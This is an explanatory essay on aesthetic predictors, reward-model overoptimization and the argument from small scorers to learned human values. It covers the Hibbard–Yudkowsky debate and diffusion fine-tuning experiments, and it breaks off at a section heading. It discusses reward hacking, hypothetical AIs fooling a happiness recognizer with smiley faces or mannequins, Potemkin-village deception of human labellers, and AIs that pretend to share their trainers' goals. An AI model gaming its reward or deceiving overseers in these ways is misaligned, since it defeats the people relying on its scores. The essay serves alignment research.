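# Small aesthetic predictors as stand-ins for large learned value models

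## Aesthetic predictors, reward models and overoptimization

An aesthetic predictor is a machine-learning model that scores images by how much it predicts people would like them. A widely used family of these predictors comes from the non-profit LAION (Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network). Developers use them to pick good-looking pictures out of enormous web datasets and to grade AI-generated images. They can also train an image generator to produce pictures that score higher. If this training goes far enough, the generator produces images that score high but look bad. Some people offer that result as a small-scale preview of what would happen if a powerful AI system optimized a learned model of human values.

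How well these scorers preview the behavior of large learned value models depends on how they are built. Most of each scorer comes from OpenAI, and the part that LAION trained is simpler than it looks.

### CLIP embeddings

LAION's predictors take as input an image's embedding, the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent it, rather than its pixels. The embeddings come from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

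CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that output embeddings, which are lists of numbers of the same length. Training uses batches of 32,768 image-text pairs, so each image has one matching text and 32,767 wrong ones. It adjusts both networks to raise the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the roughly one billion wrong pairings in each batch. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, treated as arrows from the origin. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because only the angle counts, Radford and colleagues rescale every embedding to length 1 before comparing, which places all embeddings on the surface of a sphere, in 768 dimensions for the version of CLIP that matters here.

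Captions on the internet contain plenty of words like "beautiful", and learning the visual features that go with such words helps a network match pictures with captions, even though nobody labelled the pictures as pretty or ugly.

### LAION's two predictors

In December 2021, RiversHaveWings (2021), who posted about image-generation experiments under that pseudonym, described a simple way to extract those features using AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis), a collection of about 250,000 photographs scored by members of dpchallenge.com, an online photography contest. A linear regression from CLIP embeddings to mean ratings produced a direction in the embedding space, and moving an image's embedding along it made the output more "aesthetic".

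LAION's version 1 has the same form. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes it as a linear model trained on 5,000 image-rating pairs from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), a set of AI-generated pictures that volunteers rated through a chat bot. A separate LAION dataset page gives the number as 4,000, with ratings from 0 to 10. The code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *LAION-Aesthetics_Predictor V1* page, contains a single linear layer with 768 inputs and one output, which has 769 adjustable numbers (768 weights and a constant). On either count, the model was trained on only five or six ratings per adjustable number.

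For version 2 Schuhmann lists three sources of data:

- 176,000 image-rating pairs from SAC, which had grown in the meantime
- 15,000 logos with ratings from 1 to 10, collected so that the model would cope better with text inside images
- 250,000 photographs from AVA

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the predictor in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* and recounted the images. They found 146,372 images in SAC, 26,730 logos and 255,530 photographs. Their SAC figure is consistent with Schuhmann's, since he counted ratings and they counted images, at 1.2 ratings per image. The logo figures do not agree, and neither account explains why.

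To choose LAION's final model, Schuhmann trained several networks of different depths, some with nonlinear steps between the layers and some without. The nonlinear ones had slightly lower prediction error, but he chose a linear one because in his "subjective view" it gave the most appealing results when it ranked LAION-5B, the organisation's collection of more than five billion web images. The published model's linearity therefore reflects one person's judgement of its rankings and isn't evidence that taste is linear in CLIP's features. The nonlinear networks' lower error weakly suggests that the relationship is not quite linear.

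LAION passed its filtered data to the team behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, which trained version 1 on the 600 million images with a predicted score of 5 or more. Of 2.37 billion images with English captions, only 625,000 reach 6.5, or about one in 3,800. Scores from the predictor's two versions are not interchangeable, since the first version put some 3.4 million English-captioned images above 8. Taylor and colleagues noted in January 2026 that LAION had released no successor.

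### One direction in 768 dimensions

The trained part of version 2, its head, looks like a small neural network. The copy of the code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, passes the 768 numbers of the embedding through layers of width 1,024, 128, 64 and 16 and then to a single output. The weights and constants total 927,969 parameters, which rounds to the 928,000 that ttj's *sac-logos-ava1-l14-linearMSE* lists for the converted model.

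A nonlinear function between layers makes a stack of them more powerful than a single layer. This function is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the published head, every ReLU is commented out, so the program skips it. The only other thing between the layers is dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training and does nothing when the model scores an image.

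Without nonlinearities the stack collapses. If the first layer computes W₁e + b₁ from an embedding e, and the next computes W₂ times that plus b₂, the result is

W₂(W₁e + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)e + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is one matrix times e plus one constant vector. Repeating the step through all five layers leaves a single list of 768 weights, w, and a single constant, b. The whole head is equivalent to

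score = w·e + b,

and its 928,000 parameters do the work of 769 numbers. The extra layers can influence which w the training arrives at. They can't let the head express anything that version 1's single layer couldn't.

There is one more simplification, and it depends on a detail of the code. If embeddings could have any length, a linear score would have no upper limit, since doubling the embedding would double its contribution. But the Hugging Face code divides each embedding by its length before scoring it. So does IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, an independent implementation in a library of image-quality measures, and so does GitFront's *aesthetic scorer*, a copy from a reinforcement-learning project that cites LAION's own inference script as its basis. With e of length 1, the dot product is the length of w times the cosine of the angle θ between the two arrows:

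score = b + |w| cos θ.

The highest possible score is therefore b + |w|, for an embedding that points exactly along w, and the lowest is b − |w|. There may be no image with an embedding that points exactly along w, so the highest score in practice may be lower. These implementations do not enforce the 0 to 10 range usually given for the output, which also appears in the documentation of NVIDIA's *Aesthetic Classifier* and reflects the rating scale.

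The predictor ranks images by the angle between their CLIP embeddings and one fixed direction, so two images at the same angle get the same score however much they differ otherwise. The score also doesn't depend on the text prompt, so a generator has the same target whether it is asked for a muddy boot or an alpine sunset. The score is still not a simple function of the pixels, because CLIP's image encoder is highly nonlinear.

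### What is small about an aesthetic predictor

An aesthetic predictor can be "small" because its head is small, because the network that feeds the head is small, or because its labels reflect a narrow range of human judgement. People tend to conflate these, but they have different consequences.

Although the head is tiny, its single direction captures a good deal of what people like in ordinary photographs. Hentschel, Kobs and Hotho (2022), in *CLIP knows image aesthetics*, tested this on AVA, with 229,971 photographs for training and 25,551 held back. They compared linear probes (linear models on top of a frozen network) with networks in which they fine-tuned all the weights. Accuracy below is the share of photographs correctly sorted into those with a mean rating above 5 and those with a mean rating below 5. Rank correlation measures how well the predicted order matches the order of the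 human ratings, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Model | What training on AVA adjusted | Accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "aesthetic" | nothing | 0.703 | – |
| CLIP, comparing images with an "outstanding" and a negative text prompt | nothing | 0.725 | 0.435 |
| Linear probe on an ImageNet classifier | last layer | 0.767 | 0.574 |
| The same classifier, fine-tuned | all weights | 0.793 | 0.660 |
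| Linear probe on CLIP | last layer | 0.800 | 0.683 |
| MUSIQ, an earlier image-quality network | all weights | 0.815 | 0.726 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | all weights | 0.816 | 0.731 |

The linear probe on CLIP beats a comparable network trained on ImageNet to recognise objects, even after all of that network's weights are fine-tuned. Fine-tuning CLIP itself adds only about 0.05 to the rank correlation. Hentschel and colleagues used a smaller CLIP model than LAION did, so these figures are not a test of LAION's predictor. The figures are also averages over photographs that people took and entered in a contest. A scorer can rank such photographs well and still be badly wrong about the strange images it scores highest, which rarely appear in the test set and which a generator can learn to make.

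The backbone, the large pretrained network that supplies the embeddings, is a CLIP variant, ViT-L/14. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) lists 304 million parameters for its image encoder and 124 million for its text encoder, which the aesthetic predictor doesn't need. LAION's training could adjust only 769 numbers, but giving that as the size of the complete scorer is quite misleading because the scorer also needs the image encoder. A network of 0.3 billion parameters is small by 2026 standards, but well within the range of sizes researchers have tested in reward model experiments.

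Taylor and colleagues traced the labels and found that few people had rated the SAC images and the logos. 294 AI enthusiasts rated the SAC images, with the 50 most active supplying 87.4% of the ratings, and 18 volunteers rated the logos. In both sets the median image has one rating. AVA has a mean of 210 votes per photograph, but the voters were contest members judging how good a picture was for a given theme. Pictures entered under unpleasant themes such as fear tended to get lower marks. Training treated all these scores as ratings of how much someone likes an image on a scale from 1 to 10.

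The resulting model favours realistic art. When Taylor and colleagues scored 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, 208 of 214 paintings by Édouard Cortès, who painted street scenes, reached 6.5, compared with one of 762 Picassos. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached even 6. They suggest that the photographs, about 60% of the training images, may explain the preference for realism. Not all of this should be counted as model error, since the contest voters might well have ranked the paintings the same way. The narrowness of the labels is therefore a separate issue from the size of the network, and a backbone a hundred times larger, trained on the same ratings, would presumably learn the same preferences more faithfully.

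### Reward models and overoptimization

A reward model is trained on real or simulated human judgements, and developers use its score as the target when they optimize another model. LAION's predictor began as a filter for datasets, but it becomes a reward model when someone trains a generator to raise its score.

Reward models for chatbots and newer image generators usually learn from comparisons instead of ratings. A person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks one, and training minimizes

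−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

where r is the model's score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss, known as the Bradley-Terry loss, shrinks as the preferred output pulls ahead. Only differences matter, so a score from such a model has no natural zero.

The learned score is the proxy reward, and the standard for judging the result is the gold reward. Ideally the gold reward is what people think on careful inspection, but asking people is expensive, and measuring small effects takes a great many answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They trained smaller proxies on its labels for pairs of texts, and could then cheaply compute the gold reward of any output. The gold reward in such an experiment therefore measures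 agreement with another model, and doesn't directly measure whether people would be pleased.

Overoptimization is the stage at which raising the proxy reward further lowers the gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it in almost the same way and classes it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With LAION's predictor, the images' embeddings would align more closely with w while people liked the images less.

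A proxy can overstate the gain from selection without meeting this definition. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Outputs that score 2 points above average on the proxy then have an expected gold reward only 1 point above average, because half of the apparent gain is noise. More selection still raises the expected gold reward. Gao and colleagues derive the general result, in which the real share of the gain equals the variance of the gold reward divided by the total variance. In their experiments the gold reward rose and then fell, so simple noise of this kind can't have been the whole cause.

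Researchers mostly measure how far optimization has changed a model by the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence between the optimized model and the original. If p(y) is the probability that the original model gives an output y, and q(y) is the probability that the optimized model does, the KL divergence is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs from the optimized model. It is zero when the two models give every output with the same probability, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

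The simplest method of optimization involves no training at all. In best-of-n sampling one draws n outputs from the generator and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With LAION's predictor that means generating n images and keeping the one whose embedding lies closest to w. The KL divergence here has a neat formula. Let F be the fraction of the original model's outputs that score below a given output. Selection multiplies that output's probability by n·Fⁿ⁻¹, since it wins only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log F, and for the winning output log F averages −1/n, so

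KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 this gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. For n = 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, it gives about 10. Sixty times as many samples add only about four nats, which shows that best-of-n applies fairly weak optimization pressure.

The derivation assumes that no two draws coincide. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general an upper bound. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs. Even with unlimited samples, best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, which puts it at a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original generator, while the formula keeps growing. For a generator that practically never makes the same image twice, the formula should be close to exact. Comparing KL figures between methods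 is riskier, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which changes the generator itself in many small steps, moves much further in KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization.

### The large end of the scale

The reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments are GPT-3-style language models with an added scalar head, a final part that outputs one number instead of predicting the next word. LAION's predictor has much the same layout, with a small readout on top of a large pretrained network. But LAION left CLIP frozen, so training could only choose a direction among the existing features, while fine-tuning a language model into a reward model also changes the features.

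Some recent image scorers drop the separate head. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) starts from vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, with 1 to 26 billion parameters. The largest is about 85 times the size of LAION's image encoder. The model receives the prompt, two images made from it, and written instructions on what to look for, such as whether the objects and any lettering match the request. The question is whether the second image is better than the first, and the reward is the probability the model gives to "yes" as its next word. Wu and colleagues also trained the model to explain its choices, using examples from a stronger model. In one example, a dog with black ears loses to a dog with white ears because the prompt asked for white. LAION's predictor does not use the prompt, so changing the requested ears to black would not change either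 image's score.

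## The argument from small scorers to learned human values

People who treat LAION's predictor as a preview of learned human values are making an inference with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Optimizing an image generator hard against an aesthetic predictor produces images that people dislike.
2. The cause is a property that learned scorers have in general, not a peculiarity of aesthetic predictors.
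3. A learned model of human values has that property too.
4. A powerful AI system would search that model for high scores at least as hard as anyone searches an aesthetic predictor.
5. The system would therefore reach outcomes that score high and are bad.

All scorers make errors, and most errors are harmless, so the property in premise 2 has to be something more specific. Let v(x) be how good an outcome x really is, and let the learned score be s(x) = v(x) + e(x), where e(x) is the scorer's error. A bad outcome x outscores the best outcome x* when

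e(x) − e(x*) > v(x*) − v(x).

Suppose the best possible image deserves a 9 and gets a 9. For an image that deserves a 2 to score higher, the scorer must overrate it by more than 7 points. The property is that such large overestimates exist, even if none appear in a test set, and that a search for high scores can find them.

Premise 1 is the easiest to test. The test is to optimize a generator against the predictor and ask people to judge the images at several stages, since a little optimization may improve them. For premise 2, the useful experiments change one thing about the scorer at a time. LAION's predictor ignores the prompt, uses features that were fixed during its training, and learned from a narrow group of raters. If a larger network or broader labels made the bad images go away, that would be evidence against premise 2. It would also be evidence against premise 2 if the original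 raters loved the optimized images, because then the scorer would have learned its labels correctly and the problem would be whose taste it learned.

Nobody can test premise 3 directly, because nobody has a learned model of everything people value. The nearest thing is a large reward model trained on human judgements, so it matters whether the exploitable errors in these models keep shrinking as the models grow. Premise 4 is about how people build AI systems, so testing it requires evidence on whether a system chooses its actions by searching for high scores, how far it searches, and whether an agent would search for errors in its own values.

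### Hibbard's happiness recognizer

The dispute behind these premises is much older than CLIP. In his column *Super-intelligent Machines* (*Computer Graphics*, 2001), Bill Hibbard proposed giving intelligent machines an innate love of humans. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Human happiness would then reinforce whatever the machine had been doing. The machines would also learn to predict future human happiness and use the predictions as values. In current terms, the hard-wired recognizer is a frozen reward model trained on human expressions.

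Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected on a mailing list in 2003 that a drug that made everyone euphoric would satisfy the recognizer, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. He added that the system would seem to work until it had the physical means to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world, and that its simple starting values grow richer as it builds that model. A baby, for example, loves its mother at first for warmth and milk, and later for much more. He wrote that he lived for the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

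In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky used the 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure and asked whether such an AI would end up tiling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, which would certainly not be fooled by smiley faces. This is the claim that scale prevents exploitation, although Hibbard did not say whether the extra accuracy would come from a larger network, more examples or a better algorithm.

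Yudkowsky (2006) answered the next day that size was irrelevant, using a story about tanks that he tells more fully in *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In the story, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained one on 50 photos of tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest, and it then classified another 100 photos perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the forest photos on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky argued that a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photos, could have learned the same thing. He says he never found an original source for the story and that it may not be true, so it serves only as an illustration.

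*Magical Categories* backs this up with a counting argument. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" sorts every image into yes or no, which makes 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled example rules out half of the concepts that remain, and after m different examples there are still

2^(2^65,536 − m)

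concepts that fit every label. Even with a billion labels, m is negligible next to 2^65,536. Which of the surviving concepts the network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to prefer some generalizations over others. If the training set has human smiles on one side and frowns, cats and boats on the other, "human smiles" and "human smiles plus molecular smiley faces" both fit perfectly.

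The counting is correct, but it applies just as well to recognizing cats, which networks learned to do without seeing anything like 2^65,536 images. Their inductive bias evidently matches human concepts well on ordinary inputs. The argument shows that the labels alone can't settle unfamiliar cases, which leaves open whether a network will handle them well. Yudkowsky's thought experiment also keeps the training examples fixed while the network grows, which isn't how developers have scaled up real systems. A modern scorer starts from a pretrained backbone, which gives it a lot of information beyond the few labelled photos about what people mean by a smile.

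In *Reply to AIRisk*, posted the same year, Hibbard (2006) called the smiley-face scenario contradictory because it required an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky's second reply distinguishes two abilities that this objection treats as one. Any network can tell that two pictures differ, since their pixels differ, but sorting them into "good" and "bad" as a particular person wants requires information that isn't in the pictures. "You cannot throw computing power at this problem," he wrote. A superintelligence could also know that its makers never wanted smiley faces, but this wouldn't change what it pursued if the recognizer still defined its goals.

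Hibbard had by then given up the hard-wired recognizer and wanted the system to keep learning from people what human happiness looked like. Yudkowsky thought the new version had the same flaw, since the system might count tiny speakers chirping "Good job!" as human agreement. He also thought correction would come too late, because the AI would get no feedback on molecular smiley faces until it was powerful enough to make them in vast numbers.

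Continued learning may help more than that suggests. *Magical Categories* mocks the idea of creating a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. In a 2022 discussion, a commenter pointed out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learns in roughly that way. Another answered that it also needs a search through possible moves and a constant supply of games against itself. Those games help correct the network's mistakes. When the search steers towards a position that the network overrates, the program tends to lose, and the network learns from the loss. In chess, the rules determine the winner automatically and without error. With human values, the correction has to come from people, who can be wrong, and it has to come before the mistake causes harm.

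Yudkowsky argued that even an AI that matched Hibbard's classification of every facial expression would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies, because smiles aren't what people want most. Better recognition wouldn't fix this failure, which comes from the choice of what to label. An aesthetic predictor has a milder version of the same problem, because the contest votes it learned from didn't depend only on how much voters liked the entries.

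### Faces without noses

Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile. If someone wrote down everything humans want but forgot about boredom, for example, the best future by that description might be a single perfect moment repeated forever. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) replied that one could call faces fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. Yet by 2022 neural networks could produce photographs of people who had never existed. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but networks trained on photographs of faces hardly ever do. Apart from one made of neon green goo, almost none of the faces Grace had seen on a website that generates them were badly misshapen.

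She takes this as evidence that the distance between human values and the values an AI learns from human examples, which she calls d, could be small. She says it doesn't have to be zero, because people's values already differ from one another and a slightly misaligned AI might fall within the same range. More training data should shrink d further. The exception is a system that only pretends to share its trainers' goals, for which she says d could be almost any size.

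Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) responded briefly on Twitter, and another participant copied his response into the online discussion of Grace's essay. One of his points was "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Much of the argument that followed was about what "maximally facelike" means.

The website's faces come from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator scores how likely an image is to be a real photograph. One commenter took Soares to mean the face that the generator makes from its most probable input, a list of zeros. The commenter tried this with a GAN called StyleGAN2-ADA and got a normal face.

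A second commenter replied that this was the wrong maximum. Someone who wants an excellent essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, not the most probable one. Under a language model, the most probable essay tends to be a single word, or the same word repeated if one corrects for length. Finding the best essay requires a measure of quality that stays reliable when someone searches for high scores. The equivalent for faces is the image that the discriminator scores highest. A third participant predicted that this image would look at least as inhuman as the pictures from DeepDream, a program that alters images to activate chosen parts of a neural network more strongly, but hadn't tested this.

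Jacob Cannell thought Soares's challenge was confused about how current image generators work. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, which a text prompt can steer. It produces a plausible image that fits the prompt and doesn't search for the one that fits best. More computing power makes its faces better, and Cannell saw no point at which they would turn monstrous. Planning might work the same way, with a generative model proposing realistic futures and a learned value model steering among them. A critic pointed out that Grace's faces came from a GAN, and that one could search for the image its discriminator rated highest. Cannell agreed that this was possible but said people don't usually do it unless they want something horrifying.

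For the inference from aesthetic predictors, the discriminator is the right comparison.

An aesthetic predictor rates images rather than producing them, much as a learned value model rates futures for a planner to compare. The quality of generated faces shows that networks can learn a complicated human concept in detail, which is strong evidence against the worry about missing noses. It provides little evidence about what happens when someone searches for the input a scorer rates highest. A GAN's discriminator is also an imperfect stand-in, since it is trained only to tell real photographs from its own generator's output. A grotesque result from maximizing its score would therefore be weaker evidence about a model trained on human judgements than Soares's challenge suggests.

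A commenter in the same discussion predicted that if one stopped training the discriminator but kept training the generator, the generator would start to make strange images. In normal training, the discriminator keeps learning from the generator's latest images. The commenter's case is closer to how people use aesthetic predictors, because LAION's predictor stays fixed while a generator trains against it. The recognizer in Hibbard's first proposal also stayed fixed.

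### Objections and replies

LAION's predictor is a very crude stand-in for a model of human values. If a generator trained against it stops drawing what people ask for, that is because the predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so the failure is no evidence about scorers that do.

The inference can survive this objection because it requires only that the predictor's errors have a cause that better scorers share, not that the predictor represent human values. A crude scorer can demonstrate a mechanism, but not how large its effect will be in a much better scorer. The objection therefore doesn't weaken premise 1, but premises 2 and 3 need evidence from larger scorers that are trained on better labels and take the prompt into account.

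Grace's critics made a different complaint, that learning a concept well is much easier than learning it in a way that survives a search. One participant defended Grace, saying she had only claimed that learned models don't leave out anything important, and doubted that alignment requires a scorer that can withstand an arbitrarily capable adversary. That doubt seems logically right to me, since a scorer only has to withstand the search it actually faces. But the scorer's safety then depends on limiting the search, and a more capable system can presumably search harder.

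One critic imagined replacing the learned scorer with an army of perfect human labellers. An AI optimizing for their approval could still build a Potemkin village that looks good to everyone who inspects it. Cannell replied that developers could test systems in simulated worlds and catch deception before it mattered. If the critic is right, any judge with limited information has this problem, and so would a perfectly learned model of human approval.

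Cannell's case for diffusion models leads to the objection that nobody has to search a scorer without a generative prior, meaning a model of which outputs are realistic. There is a standard way to combine the two. If p(x) is the probability of an output under the prior and s(x) is its score, the system draws outputs with probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(s(x)/β),

where β sets how strongly the prior counts. An output that is 1,000 times less probable than another under the prior needs a score advantage of β · ln 1,000, or about 6.9β, to come up equally often. With β = 1, a freakish image needs an overestimate of roughly 7 points to compete with a normal one that is equally good. With β = 0.1, 0.7 points are enough. The prior gives real protection, but the protection weakens as developers turn up the influence of the score. Cannell himself noted that in planners built on diffusion models,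 turning it up gives plans that score higher and are less realistic.

Cannell's main opponent accepted that a prior keeps faces looking normal, but argued that it does so by sacrificing quality for typicality. This does little harm with faces, because a good face is fairly typical. It could be a serious problem with plans, where people may want an AI to do something nobody has done before. As a test, the opponent proposed training a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces and using a classifier to steer it towards faces, and predicted that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get. Cannell replied that a planner can retrain its world model on its own experience, so that what counts as realistic gradually expands, and that humans plan for strange futures without much trouble. Each expansion also takes the value model further from its training examples, so it would need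 new human judgements at about the same pace.

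## What happens when an aesthetic predictor is optimized

Since 2023, several groups have trained image generators to score higher on LAION's predictor. The main experiments use early versions of Stable Diffusion and a few dozen prompts that name common animals, so they are fairly easy to compare. Most methods spoil the pictures if training runs long enough. The score a method reaches before then depends heavily on how it searches.

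### Reinforcement learning and gradients

DDPO (Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization), published in 2023, uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that typically takes 50 denoising steps to make an image in these experiments. DDPO generates a batch of images, scores them with the predictor, and adjusts the generator so that the steps behind the high-scoring images become more likely. It needs only a score for each image from the predictor.

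*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) reports that DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. Clark, Vicol and colleagues got the figure from DDPO's developers, because the aesthetic results in the original DDPO paper came from code with a bug. Very few web images reach even 6.5, so 7.4 is already far outside the ordinary range.

Clark and colleagues' own method, DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning), also uses the scorer's gradient. The generator, CLIP and the head are all differentiable, so the chain rule gives the effect on the score of a small change in any of the generator's weights. Let θ be the weights being trained, c the prompt, z the starting noise, x the finished image and η the step size. Each update is then

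θ ← θ + η ∇_θ s(x_θ(z, c)).

DRaFT freezes the original generator and trains a small set of extra weights, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). When Clark and colleagues passed the gradient back through all 50 denoising steps, it tended to explode. Passing it through only the last step gave better results for the same computation. DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. A small run, with 2,000 updates of four images each, took about an hour and a half on four Google TPU v4 chips.

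At first the images improved. Later the generator lost its variety and produced nearly the same high-scoring picture again and again.

Clark and colleagues also tried a much gentler search, leaving the generator unchanged and looking for prompt wording that raised the score. The best wording they found asked for a "stunning beautiful oil painting" of the animal, with cinematic lighting and golden-hour light. The taste is recognisable, if slightly kitschy, and generators trained much harder also tend to produce sunlit images.

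### Equal scores, unequal damage

One way to detect overoptimization without human raters is to train the generator against one scorer and track its score from another. If the second score falls while the first keeps rising, the generator is probably exploiting the first scorer. The usual choices for the second scorer are ImageReward, HPSv2 (Human Preference Score v2) and PickScore. These reward models were trained on people's preferences between images, and they score an image together with its prompt.

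*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this check to several training methods and also compared pictures from generators that had all reached an aesthetic score of about 7. DDPO's pictures closely resembled one another in style, background and sunlight, as did those from AlignProp, a gradient method similar to DRaFT. The paper's own reinforcement-learning method, TDPO (Temporal Diffusion Policy Optimization), gave more varied pictures at the same score and followed new prompts such as "Four wolves in the park" more closely. TDPO trains an additional network to estimate rewards for half-finished images, so training doesn't depend only on the final image's score.

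DDPO also learned faster and overoptimized more when Zhang and colleagues had it update the generator 100 times per round instead of twice. All these runs used the same scorer, so the differences in overoptimization must come from how they optimized the generator.

The most useful numbers come from *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, in which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 animal prompts and averaged the results over three runs. Diversity in the table is the average distance between images under LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. DAV is the paper's own method.

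| Method | How it searches | Aesthetic score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | no search | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | reinforcement learning | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TDPO | reinforcement learning | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT | gradients into the weights | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Steering only | search during generation, weights unchanged | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
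| DAV-KL | search, then imitation, with a penalty for leaving the original | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAV | search, then imitation | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV plus steering | the same, with a further search during generation | 9.18 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

DRaFT and the steering method both reached an aesthetic score of 7.22. DRaFT lost almost a third of the original generator's diversity and most of its ImageReward score, while the steering method lost no diversity and improved on ImageReward. DAV reached a much higher aesthetic score than either, and its ImageReward score didn't fall below the original generator's. A generator can evidently reach an aesthetic score of 8 or even 9 without making bad pictures of animals.

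The ImageReward figures are noisy. DDPO's has a standard deviation of 1.01 across the three runs, which is larger than its drop from the original. Lee and colleagues also took DDPO and DRaFT from the last checkpoint before they overoptimized, so longer training would have made both look worse. They didn't do this for TDPO, which may partly explain why it has the lowest diversity in the table even though Zhang and colleagues found it more varied than DDPO.

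DAV alternates between two steps. It first searches for good images by generating several candidates at each denoising step and favouring those likely to end in a high score. It then trains the generator to imitate what the search found. The search aims at the distribution from the previous section, in which an output's probability is proportional to p(x) · exp(s(x)/β), but p is now the generator as it stands after the last round. If every round were exact, k rounds would give

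p₀(x) · exp(k · s(x)/β),

where p₀ is the original generator. The effective β after k rounds is β/k, so the original generator's protection weakens with each round. That is a good reason for the penalty in DAV-KL, which kept more diversity and ended with a lower aesthetic score.

The imitation step helps preserve variety. Many reinforcement-learning methods minimize a KL divergence averaged over the generator's own outputs, which can stay low even when the generator leaves out whole groups of good images. DAV instead averages over the images that the search found, so the divergence is large if the generator gives a group of them very low probability.

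*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tracks how images degrade as the aesthetic score rises. It distinguishes semantic collapse, in which the images stop showing what the prompt described, from diversity collapse, in which they all come to look alike. DRaFT showed both across four successive checkpoints, as the animals turned into abstract textures and the backgrounds became more similar.

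The paper's own method, soft Q-function fine-tuning, also follows the scorer's gradient, but from half-denoised images. A second model predicts the finished image from the noisy one in a single step, and the generator is trained to raise the predicted image's score. A penalty on KL divergence keeps the generator close to the original, and a discount factor reduces the weight of the early steps, where the prediction is least reliable. The method reached scores close to 8 with much better prompt alignment and diversity than DRaFT. Removing the discount factor eventually gave a higher aesthetic score, but alignment and diversity dropped significantly.

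In another of their experiments, the training method could query LAION's predictor only a limited number of times and had to train its own approximation from the scores it received. The setup comes from *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). The paper's method, SEIKO, alternates between collecting new scores, retraining the approximation and updating the generator. It adds a bonus for images whose scores are uncertain, to encourage exploration, and penalizes moving away from both the original generator and the latest version.

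In tests by Kang and colleagues, two versions of SEIKO reached aesthetic scores of 7.49 and 7.80, with ImageReward scores of −1.08 and −1.69. Soft Q-function fine-tuning reached 7.87, with ImageReward scores of 1.10 and 1.14. The aesthetic scores come from LAION's predictor itself, so mistakes in SEIKO's approximation of it can't explain why SEIKO's images scored so well. New scores from the predictor can correct the approximation where the two differ, but if the predictor overrates an image, scoring that image again produces the same overestimate.

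### Sorting the damage by cause

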